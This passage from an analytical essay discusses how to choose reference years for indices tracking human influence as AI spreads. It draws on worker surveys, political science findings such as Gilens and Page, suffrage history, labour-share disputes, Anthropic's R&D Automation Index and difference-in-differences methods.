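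If they are right about the monitoring, computers were already reducing individual control twenty years before 2012. Technology also increased control, since people who used advanced technology generally had more discretion than other employees. The number of workers using computers would therefore have been a poor guide to how much control they had, as the number using AI may be now.

AI is unlikely to have caused much of the fall up to 2024. Henseke, Davies and colleagues found in *What Drives AI and Robot Adoption?* that 20 per cent of workers used software that incorporated AI in 2023–24. To account for all 10 points lost since 2012, AI would have had to take high discretion away from half of those users. Also, if discretion fell steadily, less than 2 of the 10 points were lost after ChatGPT's release.

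The pattern of losses supports the same conclusion. Between 2017 and 2024 discretion fell most among women, and among associate professionals (such as technicians), carers and sales staff. WISERD's *Bringing work home* reports that AI use was concentrated among men, younger people and those in well-paid, skilled jobs. Software may still have taken control from some carers, for instance by setting the order and length of their home visits, but such software often follows fixed rules and doesn't need generative AI.

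This could change by the next survey, because the share of workers using AI rose from 15 to 24 per cent between the third quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024. AI was spreading quickly in 2024 but had probably not yet affected most people's discretion, so the 2024 figure may prove a more useful pre-AI value for British task discretion than a guess at the 2022 level.

### A say in the organisation's decisions

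Another measure in the same survey has risen since 2012. Interviewers ask employees how much say they have in decisions that change how they do their jobs, such as a reorganisation of the department. This question is closer to measuring the distribution of influence within a firm than task discretion is, which is about individual control. The share with a great deal or quite a lot of say fell from 37 per cent in 2001 to 26 per cent in 2012. It recovered to 30 per cent in 2017, close to its 1992 level, and fell again to 27.6 per cent in 2024.

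Employees' influence over these decisions has fallen by a quarter since 2001 but risen by 6 per cent since 2012. Both calculations are correct, but 2012 was the lowest point on record, and an index that starts at a low point will tend to show an improvement.

The next table gives both measures for 2024 with each possible reference year set at 100. The estimates for 2019 and 2022 assume that task discretion fell in a straight line from 2012 to 2024.

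| Reference year | High task discretion in 2024 | Say over organisational decisions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 55 | About 92 |
| 2012 | 77 | 106 |
| 2019 | No survey; about 89 on a straight line | No survey; 92 if measured from 2017 |
| 2022 | No survey; about 95 on a straight line | No survey |

An agency that investigated any fall of more than 10 per cent would investigate task discretion if it measured from 1992, 2012 or 2019, but not from 2022. The fall from 2019 only narrowly exceeds the threshold, and the 2019 figure is an estimate. The agency would not investigate organisational decisions from any of these four years, because it would miss the fall between 2001 and 2012.

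An index that counted the staff meetings in managers' own records would show employees gaining influence in the years when they felt they were losing it. In 2024, 74 per cent of employees reported that their employer held meetings where staff could express their views, up from 65 per cent in 2017. But Gallie concludes that about half of employees have regarded such meetings mainly as a way for managers to pass information down.

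Averages also hide differences between groups. The Resolution Foundation, a British research group that studies living standards, found in *Low earners have lost their job satisfaction premium over higher paid staff* that the share of low earners with a say over changes to their work fell from 44 to 27 per cent between 1992 and 2017. The overall figure from Gallie and colleagues was about the same in both years. The two sources may define "a say" differently, but if their measures are similar, higher earners gained roughly what low earners lost.

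### Do Americans think they have a say in government?

The longest record of how much political influence people think they have comes from the American National Election Studies, which have surveyed Americans around most national elections since 1948. Political scientists call this belief political efficacy. Interviewers ask people whether they agree with statements such as "I don't think public officials care much what people like me think". About a quarter agreed with that statement in 1960 and about two-thirds in 1994, which is a large loss of perceived influence.

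The answers can change a great deal between elections, however. About half agreed in 1992, so starting from that year gives a very different result from starting in 1994. Nothing in American government changed enough in those two years to give a sixth of the population less influence. People were probably reacting partly to the politicians of the moment.

The question also changed. *Public Offices Don't Care*, a page of charts drawn from these surveys, notes that interviewers began offering a neutral answer, "neither agree nor disagree", in 1988. Suppose 50 people in 100 used to agree and 50 to disagree. If 8 of those who agreed and 7 of those who disagreed choose the neutral answer, the share who agree falls from 50 to 42 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Counting only those who take a side gives 42 out of 85, or 49 per cent, close to the original 50. This correction works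 only if the neutral answer draws about equally from both sides, and nobody can check that for 1960.

Trust in government is easier to follow year by year, but it is at best a stand-in for influence, because people can trust a government they have no influence over or distrust one they can vote out. Pew Research Center (2024) reported that 22 per cent of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right always or most of the time. About three-quarters did in 1958, so trust has fallen by more than two-thirds since then. But it had risen by 29 per cent since March 2019, when Pew Research Center (2023) put it at 17 per cent, and by 10 per cent since May 2022, when it was 20 per cent.

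In this series, even the choice of month affects the measured loss. Trust was 27 per cent in April 2020 and 20 per cent in August. The 2024 figure is a loss of about a fifth from April 2020 but a gain of a tenth from August. Averaging over several years would avoid the problem. Climate scientists use a fifty-year average for a similar reason, since a single hot summer could otherwise change the result.

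### Do people feel in control of their lives?

Psychologists use the term locus of control for whether people think their lives depend mainly on their own actions (an internal locus) or on luck and powerful others (an external one). *It's Beyond My Control* (Twenge, Zhang and Im, 2004) collected 97 published samples of American college students, 18,310 people in all, who had filled in the same questionnaire between 1960 and 2002. The questionnaire asks people to choose between pairs of statements, for example that what happens to them is their own doing, or that they sometimes lack control over the direction of their lives. The paper compared each sample's average score with the year its members answered.

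Scores became more external by about 0.8 standard deviations over the period. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student in 2002 felt less in control than about 79 per cent of students in the early 1960s. Samples of children aged 9 to 14 showed a similar change.

That would be a serious loss, and it ended ten years before the earliest candidate year. But the samples came from whichever classes researchers happened to test, and far more Americans went to college in 2002 than in 1960, so the students may have come from different backgrounds. Trzesniewski and Donnellan (2010) avoided this problem by using annual national surveys of more than 470,000 high-school seniors from 1976 to 2006, and found little meaningful change in locus of control. The two studies used different questions, samples and starting years, so it's hard to say which difference matters most. The national samples are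 better evidence for the years they cover, but they can't show whether most of the change came before 1976.

The World Values Survey, run in dozens of countries since 1981, asks people to rate how much free choice and control they have over the way their lives turn out, from 1 to 10. Inglehart, Foa and colleagues (2008) found that the average rating had risen in most countries surveyed repeatedly up to 2007. Many of those countries had become democracies or much richer in that time. Poles, for example, had good reason to feel freer in 2005 than in 1989, regardless of how task discretion was changing in Britain.

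This survey also has gaps at the candidate years. Each round takes several years and reaches different countries at different times. The round nearest to 2012 ran from 2010 to 2014 and reached the United States in 2011 and Germany in 2013. The next round reached the United States in 2017 and Britain in 2022, so a worldwide figure for 2019 would combine answers from before and after the pandemic.

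Both surveys measure how much control people feel they have, which can differ from how much they actually have. Someone whose feed is chosen by software may feel entirely free, so the surveys are better at detecting losses that people notice.

### Has labour's share of income been stable?

The labour share is the longest series on reliance on people, and researchers disagree about whether it was falling before AI. Kulveit and colleagues write that the American share has stayed remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. They cite the Penn World Table, a database of national accounts, and the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1961 listed stable shares of income among the basic facts of economic growth. But neither source covers the whole century, because the Penn World Table begins in 1950 and Kaldor's evidence ends by 1961.

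Other economists find that labour's share has fallen. In the official American series for businesses outside farming, it fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent in the mid-2010s. Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, found that labour's share of company income worldwide had fallen by about 5 percentage points since the mid-1970s. Of the 59 countries with at least 15 years of data, 42 showed a downward trend.

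Part of the disagreement is about scale. A fall from 63 to 57 amounts to several hundred billion dollars a year that would otherwise have gone to American workers, though on a chart that runs from 0 to 100 the line looks roughly stable at around 60. A 6-point change also matters a lot for an indicator with an alarm threshold.

The rest is about method, and much of that concerns how statisticians treat the self-employed. Suppose a plumber with her own business earns $80,000 a year. Some of this is pay for her work and some is a return on her van and tools, but she never has to separate them. Statisticians can assume that she earns the same hourly pay as an employee. If she works 1,800 hours and employees earn $30 an hour, they count $54,000 as labour income and $26,000 as capital income. If they instead attribute three-quarters of her earnings to labour, her labour income is $60,000. Elsby,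 Hobijn and Şahin (2013) concluded that about a third of the apparent fall in the main American series came from the treatment of the self-employed, which leaves about two-thirds as a real decline.

The dispute matters because any effect of AI is measured against the earlier trend. If the share had been stable until AI arrived, any later fall would look like an effect of AI. If it had been falling by half a point a year since 2000, it would have reached about 50 per cent by 2026 even without AI. Suppose the 2026 figure is 54 per cent. Workers would then have 3 points less than on a flat line from 57 in 2012, but 4 points more than on the falling line, and both comparisons would be accurate.

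Karabarbounis and Neiman attributed about half of the global decline to cheaper machinery, especially computers, which companies bought in place of labour. By their account, companies had been doing this for more than thirty years before 2012. An index starting in 2012 would include the same process in AI's measured effect once the new machines used machine learning.

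## Does every past year already contain disempowerment?

An earlier reference year takes in more of the influence that people lost before AI, but earlier years also shut more people out. Some conclude that no past year can be a neutral starting point. Their argument has three steps:

1. In every candidate year, many people had little influence.
2. An index treats the level in its reference year as no loss.
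3. So every reference year hides a loss.

An index sets its reference year at 100, however little influence people had then. Whether many people had little influence is a question of fact, and the best-known evidence comes from American politics. But even if they did, they had not necessarily lost any. In 1965, for example, Swiss women had never been able to vote in federal elections, so they had not lost that right.

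### Whose preferences become American policy?

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Page studied whose wishes the federal government follows. They used 1,779 national survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking whether people favoured a specific policy change, such as adding prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Gilens and his assistants then checked whether the government had made each change within four years.

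For each question, they estimated how many people in the middle of the income scale and at the 90th percentile were in favour. Households at the 90th percentile received about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, so they were affluent but not very rich. The researchers also recorded which powerful interest groups, such as trade unions and large industries, supported or opposed each change. They then calculated how well each of these three sets of preferences predicted policy, first separately and then in the same calculation.

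| Whose preferences | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens seem to get their way when their preferences are considered alone, because they and the affluent usually want the same things. Once the calculation allows for what the affluent want, the link between average citizens' preferences and policy almost disappears. If the other two groups are neutral, a policy change has about a 30 per cent chance of happening whether few average citizens want it or most do. As support among the affluent rises from one in five to four in five, the chance rises from 18 to 45 per cent. Gilens and Page call this "democracy by coincidence", because ordinary people get what they want only when more influential people want it too.

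Their data also suggest that the public had only weak collective control over policy. Even when 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 per cent of the time. The separation of powers and the rules of Congress make it easier to block a change than to pass one.

### Did average citizens really have no influence?

Bashir (2015) objected that this method cannot reliably separate two groups that agree so often. If two friends nearly always want to eat at the same restaurant, only the few evenings when they disagree help show who decides.

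Bashir tested the method on artificial data in which average citizens' true influence was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent. In more than 20 per cent of trials, the method wrongly reported that they had almost no influence. Gilens replied in 2016 that the test was faulty. Bashir had generated about 50,000 sets of data and kept only about 2,500 that resembled the real data in certain ways, which favoured sets in which average citizens happened to look weak. He had also converted the results into yes-or-no outcomes in a way that reduced everyone's influence. When Gilens removed both steps, the method made the error in less than 1 per cent of trials. That seems a good answer to Bashir's test.

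Bashir also counted who won, and Gilens's reply did not deal with the count. Average and affluent citizens were on opposite sides in 185 cases, and average citizens got their way in 47 per cent of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien took the same approach in *When do the Rich Win?* and found, according to a summary by the research institute IFS, that the two groups agree about 90 per cent of the time and that the rich win 53 per cent of the disagreements.

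Those nearly even figures don't show equal influence, because people can win without having any. The government made about a third of the changes in the data. Suppose that average citizens opposed the change in 60 of every 100 disagreements and favoured it in 40. If the government ignored everybody and made a third of the changes at random, average citizens would win 40 of the disagreements where they opposed the change and about 13 of those where they favoured it, or 53 in all. They actually won 47. The 60 to 40 split is a guess, though Bashir found that average citizens more often preferred to leave things as they were. If it is roughly right, the affluent did better than chance but still lost nearly half the disagreements.

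The political scientist Peter Enns argued in 2015 that it may make little practical difference whether the government follows middle earners or the affluent. Suppose that 70 per cent of middle earners and 55 per cent of the affluent support a new road, while 40 per cent and 25 per cent support a new airport. The groups differ in how much they support each project, but a government that builds only the more popular one will build the road whichever group it follows. Enns found that the two groups usually rank policies in the same order.

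Agreement with the affluent protects average citizens only while it lasts. It might end if employers switched to AI and had less reason to support the schools and hospitals that keep their workers educated and healthy. If average citizens owe most of their success to this agreement, they could lose a great deal without any change in the voting system.

Later research has not settled how unequal influence is. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) studied 49 US Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent and neglected the effect of party. Wouter Schakel found that Dutch policy followed the views of high earners much more closely than those of other people, and researchers found a similar pattern in Germany. But political scientists who compared taxes and benefits in rich democracies with people's economic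 interests found that policy mostly served the middle class, and that this changed little as incomes became more unequal.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that influence was unequal better than the claim that average citizens had none. It also does little to show whether they lost influence, because Gilens and Page treat 1981 to 2002 as a single period and their main result doesn't measure change over time. Average citizens may have had just as little influence in 1950, when many of them could not vote.

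### Who could vote in 1900, 1950 and 1970?

The history of the vote is firmer evidence that many people had little influence, and it shows why an earlier reference year doesn't help.

| Year | Some of the people who could not vote |
|---|---|
| 1900 | Women in national elections everywhere except New Zealand; about four in ten British men; most black men in the American South |
| 1950 | Black South Africans; women in Switzerland and Greece; most First Nations people in Canada; most people in Europe's African colonies |
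| 1970 | Black South Africans; women in Switzerland; people in Brazil and Peru who could not read; Americans aged 18 to 20 in most states |
| 2012 | An estimated 5.8 million Americans with criminal convictions; Saudi women, even in local elections; most foreign residents in most countries |

Even this table overstates past influence, because a vote gives people little influence without a real choice. Spaniards lived under a dictatorship in 1950 and 1970, and so did most people in eastern Europe.

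No year in the table had a fully empowered population, and exclusions were mostly wider in the earlier years. Most of the excluded people, though, had not lost influence they once had. Greek women, for example, gained the vote in national elections in 1952, so an index of their influence starting in 1950 would correctly show a rise.

Black men in Louisiana did lose influence. About 130,000 of them were registered to vote in 1896. The state then adopted a constitution that required voters to pass a literacy test or own property, but exempted most white men whose fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote. By 1900 only about 5,000 black men were still registered. An index of their influence that started in 1900 would hide this loss, which was less than four years old. The argument is therefore right about Louisiana in 1900 but wrong about Greece in 1950, so anyone who uses a reference year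 has to check whether people had lost influence before it.

An index can also hide such a loss when researchers survey only the people who still have rights. A survey asking registered voters in Louisiana how much say they had might have found much the same answers in 1896 and 1900, because the people who had lost their say were no longer registered. Researchers need to count the same population every year, including the people whom the law excludes.

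### Did people gain the vote because states needed them?

Duvenaud calls liberal democracy an "aberration", a brief exception in a history in which ordinary people had almost no control over their governments. He argued in an interview with Wiblin that democracy spread because it made countries stronger, not because rulers became more enlightened. Countries that educated people and gave them political power built better armies and more productive economies, and others had to follow or fall behind. On this view, Western states have treated people well for the past two or three hundred years because they needed them.

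The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, likewise argued that governments became more responsive partly because rulers needed taxes and soldiers. The timing of reforms often fits this explanation. In 1918, after millions of men had fought in the First World War and women had taken over many of their jobs, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all British men over 21 and most women over 30.

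However, states have often needed people without giving them power. Prussia made schooling compulsory in 1763 and had no elected parliament until 1848. The Soviet Union depended on its workers and soldiers as much as any democracy did. Swiss employers relied on women's work for decades before women could vote in federal elections. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when no war or shortage of workers forced it to. Being needed probably helps people win a say, but they still have to organise and demand it.

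The same history shows that influence can be narrowly distributed in a year when society relies heavily on people. In 1912 about four in ten British men and all British women could not vote in general elections. That spring nearly a million coal miners went on strike, and within about a month Parliament passed a law giving them minimum wages. Many of the strikers probably had no vote, but factories, railways and ships could not run without their coal.

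South Africa in the 1970s is a more extreme case. The black majority could not vote for the national parliament, yet the country's mines, farms and factories depended on their labour. In 1973 tens of thousands of black workers in and around Durban went on strike, although they had almost no legal way to do so. The government began to recognise their trade unions in 1979. For South Africa, 1973 would be a reasonable reference year for an index of how far the economy relied on people, though it is no model of human influence.

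Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past societies seized property, took away rights and even committed genocide. But they point out that these societies still depended on people, which left some people with influence and could bring a system down if it failed to meet basic needs. They can therefore accept that the past was often terrible and still expect something new from AI, which could end that dependence.

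If Duvenaud is right, the candidate years also fail the test of being ordinary, because years in which most adults could vote are highly unusual in the past three thousand years. The index would then measure a return to normal from an exceptional peak. That wouldn't make the fall less harmful, but it would make recovery less likely, because nothing would push states to restore the vote once they stopped needing people.

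### Were institutions "fairly aligned" to begin with?

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, governments and other large systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want. An essay posted on an online forum in 2026 disputes this. Its author accepts that AI could erode human influence in the way the paper describes, but thinks AI would be speeding up an existing decline, because people had already become less able to understand events and act together, and institutions could no longer correct their own failures.

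The essay offers American evidence from schools, the news media and government:

- The share of adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, and pupils' progress had started to slow years before the pandemic.
- In 1987 regulators dropped the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to present contrasting views on public issues. Later changes in the law let a few companies buy up many more stations.
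- Government follows wealthy citizens and organised interests, according to Gilens and Page.

The literacy figures are worrying, and generative AI cannot explain a slowdown that started in schools years before 2020. But showing a decline also requires reference years, and the essay uses a different one for each field. The period before 1987 is a doubtful example of good government. The Fairness Doctrine dates from 1949, when officials in the American South kept most black people from voting. The essay describes institutions that once centred on the needs of the many, but that was true for only some people. Gilens and Page's result doesn't show a decline either, because it covers a single period.

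Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipated the objection. In a footnote, they say they don't mean that institutions satisfy people completely or in every case, and they take no position on whether institutions are ethical or just. They claim only that certain mechanisms maintain some degree of alignment and that AI threatens those mechanisms. The forum essay treats this as a retreat from "fairly aligned" to "some degree". The wording is weaker, but the main argument needs only the weaker claim, because people can lose what protection they have even if it was never adequate. Kulveit and colleagues also say that some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people and that AI may pursue those outcomes more effectively, so they don't assume that all institutions served people well before AI.

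The essay raises a problem that the footnote does not resolve. If people and institutions were already bad at noticing and correcting failures, they may not respond when an index falls. Setting the index at 100 in 2012 would then falsely suggest that institutions were working properly that year.

### A zero point is not a good state

The usual reply to the claim that every past year already contains some disempowerment is that a reference year only has to be a baseline for measuring change. A doctor who records a new patient's weight as 50 kilograms can compare later weights with it without judging 50 kilograms to be healthy. If the patient weighs 47 kilograms at the next visit, he has lost 3 kilograms, even if he was already too thin at the first.

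The reply works for detecting a fall in influence. An index of American voters' influence that starts in 2012 can show that they had less in 2026, as long as researchers measure the same thing in both years. Millions of people could not vote in 2012, and the affluent had more influence than everyone else, but those facts don't make the comparison wrong.

However, if average citizens' separate influence over policy really was 0.03, as Gilens and Page estimated, an index of it could hardly fall, whatever AI did to American politics. If it was closer to 0.4, as in Bashir's test, a fall might be large enough to detect. The dispute over Gilens and Page's result therefore affects which indicators are worth tracking. If the low figure is right, governments' reliance on people would be a better indicator, because governments still needed average citizens' taxes and labour even if they ignored their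 opinions.

The reply fails for alarm thresholds, because they depend on how much influence people had at the start. Suppose that in two countries, people can no longer win back influence once their score falls below 40. An agency raises the alarm when a country's score falls 15 per cent below its level in the reference year.

| | Score in the reference year | Alarm sounds at | Danger point |
|---|---|---|---|
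| Country A | 60 | 51 | 40 |
| Country B | 45 | About 38 | 40 |

Country A gets its warning with 11 points to spare. Country B gets its warning after it has passed the danger point, because it started with so little influence that a small fall was serious. The doctor has the same problem if she tells every patient to call when they lose 10 per cent of their weight, since someone who is already dangerously thin should call much sooner. Nobody knows where the danger point for human influence lies, or whether there is one, but an agency that has only an index starting at 100 could not tell how close a country was to that point even if it were known.

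The reply also fails when people promise to restore the influence people had in an earlier year. A patient who returns to 50 kilograms is still too thin. Likewise, restoring the influence people had in 1950 would give a lot to white men in Louisiana but very little to their black neighbours.

More recent years have the same problem on a smaller scale. In 2012, Florida law denied the vote for life to almost everyone convicted of a felony unless the governor and cabinet restored it. In 2018, nearly two-thirds of the state's voters chose to restore it to most of those who had completed their sentences, though legislators soon required them to pay their court fines and fees first. A literal return to the influence Floridians had in 2012 would cancel that gain. People who want to restore human influence would do better to list the powers everyone should have, such as a vote, a hearing before an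 official cuts off their income, and a realistic chance of changing a policy that most people oppose. A past year can still show that a society has managed to provide some of them.

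## Can each field have its own reference year?

Machines took over decisions in some fields decades earlier than in others, so researchers could give each field its own reference year. Lending might start before credit scores spread, while office writing might start in 2022. A composite index would then combine each field's change since its own year. This would avoid leaving out most of a field's loss of human influence, provided someone had measured that influence early enough. Researchers would need a fixed rule for choosing the years, because picking them one by one could produce almost any result.

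### Three ways to date a field

The most cautious rule is to use the year before a field first let a machine make its decisions, because machines can't have reduced anyone's influence by then. But that year often has no data. For American lending it is 1957, when nobody seems to have counted loan officers' decisions. A first deployment may also affect hardly anyone. Each early credit scorecard, for example, covered only one lender's customers.

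Another rule sets the date at the point when machines first make a certain share of the decisions, such as a quarter or a half. This ignores small trials but requires a regular record of who decides, and the threshold is arbitrary. If high-frequency firms' share of American trading rose steadily from a fifth in 2005 to three-fifths in 2009, it reached a quarter in mid-2005 and a half in 2008, so the choice of threshold moves the reference year by about three years. The rule can also leave a field without a date, as it would the benefits office, because the Dutch risk model only chose which claims staff would check.

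The third possibility is to take the last measurement before AI use became normal. This gives a figure wherever anybody measured in time, but the reference year then depends on when surveys were run. About 15 per cent of British workers used AI software by late 2023. If use by one worker in ten counts as normal, the last suitable survey of task discretion is from 2017, but if the threshold is half of all workers, the 2024 survey is suitable. Change measured from 2017 would include the effects of the pandemic, while the 2024 figure might already include some of AI's effect.

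The last-measurement rule is the most practical, as long as researchers also publish how much machines were already doing at the time of the measurement. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether the field's baseline comes from before AI or only from before AI became common.

| Field | First use | Use became normal | Was human influence measured before then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American consumer lending | 1958 | Mid-1990s | Barely; a study of Boston mortgages, but no count of loan officers' decisions |
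| American share trading | By the 1980s | 2005–2009 | No; exchanges counted trades, not who chose them |
| News and video feeds | 2000s | By about 2013 | No; only scattered company figures |
| Dutch student grants | By the early 1980s | After 1986 | No; only later accounts of what officials used to decide |
| Biomedical writing | By 2022, rarely | 2024–2025 | Yes, for reliance on people; dated abstracts go back decades |
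| AI research at Anthropic | Before 2025 | 2025–2026 | Partly; a figure for February 2026, when AI already helped with much of the work |

Separate reference years therefore help more with choosing dates than with finding data. In the four fields that machines entered first, there is little or no earlier data to compare with today's figures. The dates for lending and student grants are also based on points tables and fixed rules, not machine learning. An index limited to machine learning would date American mortgage lending much later, because the regulator did not approve a score built partly with machine learning until October 2022.

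### AI research at Anthropic

AI research is unusual because somebody measured AI's part in it early in the change. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which introduced its R&D Automation Index. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

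Anthropic's own models made these ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the procedure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If Claude overrated automation equally in both months, the rise is still real, though its size may be wrong. If Anthropic rated February's work against the July list, the ratings would miss any work that people had given up by July.

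AI had also entered the field well before February 2026. In an August 2025 survey, which PYMNTS describes in *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing*, Anthropic employees said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. So February can be the reference for how much work AI leads, but not for how much it helps with. The employees' estimates are also rough. METR (2026), an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a different staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

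A reference level so close to zero also makes ratios useless. Claude's share rose 52-fold if the February share was 0.5 per cent, and 260-fold if it was 0.1 per cent. A better measure is the share of work that Claude does not lead, which fell from just over 99 per cent to 74 per cent, or from 100 to about 75 on an index. That is a large fall in reliance on people in six months, but it is weak evidence about individual control, because a researcher who supervises Claude may decide more about the direction of a project than one who used to write all the code.

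Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. METR also studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving, not who led the work. *When AI Builds AI*, by Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET, warns that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary" releases from companies. Anthropic says it will let outside evaluators monitor the figures, which would help, but the field would still lose its record if the company stopped publishing.

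### One common year or three separate years

The effect of giving each field its own reference year is easiest to see in a composite index. All the numbers in the next table are invented. The levels are the percentage of decisions that people make by their own judgement in each of three fields, and the composite is the simple average of the three field indexes.

| Field (invented) | Own reference year | Level then | Level in 2022 | Level in 2026 | 2026 index, 2022 = 100 | 2026 index, own year = 100 |
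|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 1990 | 80 | 20 | 16 | 80 | 20 |
| News | 2008 | 60 | 30 | 27 | 90 | 45 |
| Writing | 2022 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Composite | | | | | 80 | 45 |

People have lost a fifth of their influence if 2022 is the reference year for every field, and more than half if each field has its own. The field with the largest loss also changes, from writing to lending, so an agency with money to investigate one field would choose differently depending on which reference years it used.

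The figure of 80 measures how much has changed since 2022. The figure of 45 is harder to interpret because it combines 36 years of change in lending with 18 in news and 4 in writing, so the 55 per cent loss has no single starting date. Much of the loss in lending would also be due to points tables, so the composite would not measure the effect of machine learning.

Separate years also make the composite less sensitive to new losses in the fields that changed first. Suppose lenders take a quarter of the remaining decisions away from people in 2027, so the level in lending falls from 16 to 12. Measured against the common year, lending's index drops from 80 to 60 and the composite loses nearly 7 points. With separate years, lending's index drops from 20 to 15 and the composite loses less than 2.

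The dating rule also affects the result. If nobody measured lending until 1996, when the level had already fallen to 40, its index for 2026 would be 40 and the composite would be about 52. Three rules and three fields allow 27 combinations of dates, so an index-maker who has seen the data could choose the most alarming or most reassuring result. Index-makers should therefore choose one rule for all the fields and publish it before they calculate anything.

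### Late adopters as a comparison

One advantage of different dates is that a field that adopts AI late can show what would probably have happened in an early field without it. Economists call this staggered adoption, which *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) defines as a setting where those who adopt something never stop. *Difference-in-Differences with Unpoolable Data* (2024), following a 2021 paper by Callaway and Sant'Anna, uses the year before each group adopted as that group's reference year, which is the same idea as giving each field its own.

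If $x$ is the indicator, $g$ the field that adopted, $c$ a field that has not adopted yet, and $r$ the year before $g$ adopted, the estimated effect in year $t$ is

$$E_{g,t} = (x_{g,t} - x_{g,r}) - (x_{c,t} - x_{c,r})$$

Suppose call centres adopt AI in 2023 and courts still have not by 2026. Between 2022 and 2026, the share of staff with high task discretion falls from 50 to 40 per cent in call centres and from 70 to 66 per cent in courts. The estimated effect is (40 − 50) − (66 − 70), or a loss of 6 percentage points. The method attributes the other 4 points lost in call centres to something that also affected courts, such as tighter budgets.

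This works only if call centres would have lost the same 4 points without AI, which is doubtful for two such different workplaces. *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023), a survey of these methods, discusses whether the best comparison is with those who adopt in the next period, those who adopt later or those who never do. Plumbers may never hand their decisions to AI, but their work is too unlike office work to make a good comparison. Fields about to adopt AI are more similar, but they may already be preparing for it. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) notes that including them may make the estimate more precise, assuming they don't react in advance. A bank that plans to buy lending software next year might well stop training loan officers this year.

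The method also leaves out the fields that adopted machines first. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) drops anyone who had already adopted at the first measurement, because there are no data on how they would have done otherwise. On the dates above, lending, share trading and feeds would probably drop out. Once every field has adopted, there is nothing left to compare the later years with, and language models are spreading through office work much faster than credit scores spread through lending. The method also assumes that adoption is permanent, but Michigan ended its automatic fraud findings in 2015 and the Dutch benefits office abandoned its risk model.

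The comparison weakens further when fields affect one another, as Kulveit and colleagues expect. Suppose the courts in the example use no AI, but people use it to write far more claims, leaving judges less time for each one. If 3 of the 4 points lost in the courts came from these claims, only 1 point had nothing to do with AI. The loss due to AI in call centres would then be 9 points, not 6. As AI's effects spread, the late field loses more and the measured effect shrinks. Spillover could also make the measured effect too large, for example if AI helped lawyers settle disputes early and gave judges more time.

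Comparing fields is most useful soon after the first ones adopt AI, before the effects spread to others. If a loss of human influence affects all of society at once, as when a government no longer needs its citizens' taxes, there is no unaffected field to compare against.

### Averaging several years

Averaging several years, which would steady the series on Americans' trust in government, can also help with the British skills survey. Its 2024 index for employees' say over organisational decisions is 106 measured from 2012 and 92 measured from 2017. Measured from the average of those two years, 28 per cent, the index is 99, which is probably the fairest figure. But adding 2001 raises the average to 31 per cent and lowers the index to 89, so the result still depends on which years are chosen.

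Averaging helps less when an indicator is already falling. If a measure drops by 2 points a year from 60 in 2015 to 50 in 2020, the six-year average is 55, the level halfway between 2017 and 2018. Averaging doesn't remove the earlier trend, so researchers have to allow for it separately. Yearly figures for several earlier years are more useful for this, because they show whether two fields were moving in parallel before one adopted AI. *Using Multiple Pre-treatment Periods to Improve Difference-in-Differences and Staggered Adoption Design* (2021) extends a method of this kind to groups that adopt at different dates.

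A longer reference period evens out accidents, but it can't correct an error that runs through the whole period, as METR's work at Anthropic shows. According to Globaia, an organisation that summarised the findings, METR compared the recent pace of improvement with the pace over the twenty months from March 2024 to October 2025 and estimated that the recent pace was about twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the company might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster than it was.

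Averaging 2010 to 2019 would not remove credit scores from lending or give a vote to people the law excluded throughout the decade. Averaging February to August 2026 at Anthropic would include the rise in Claude's share in the baseline that researchers wanted to compare that rise with.
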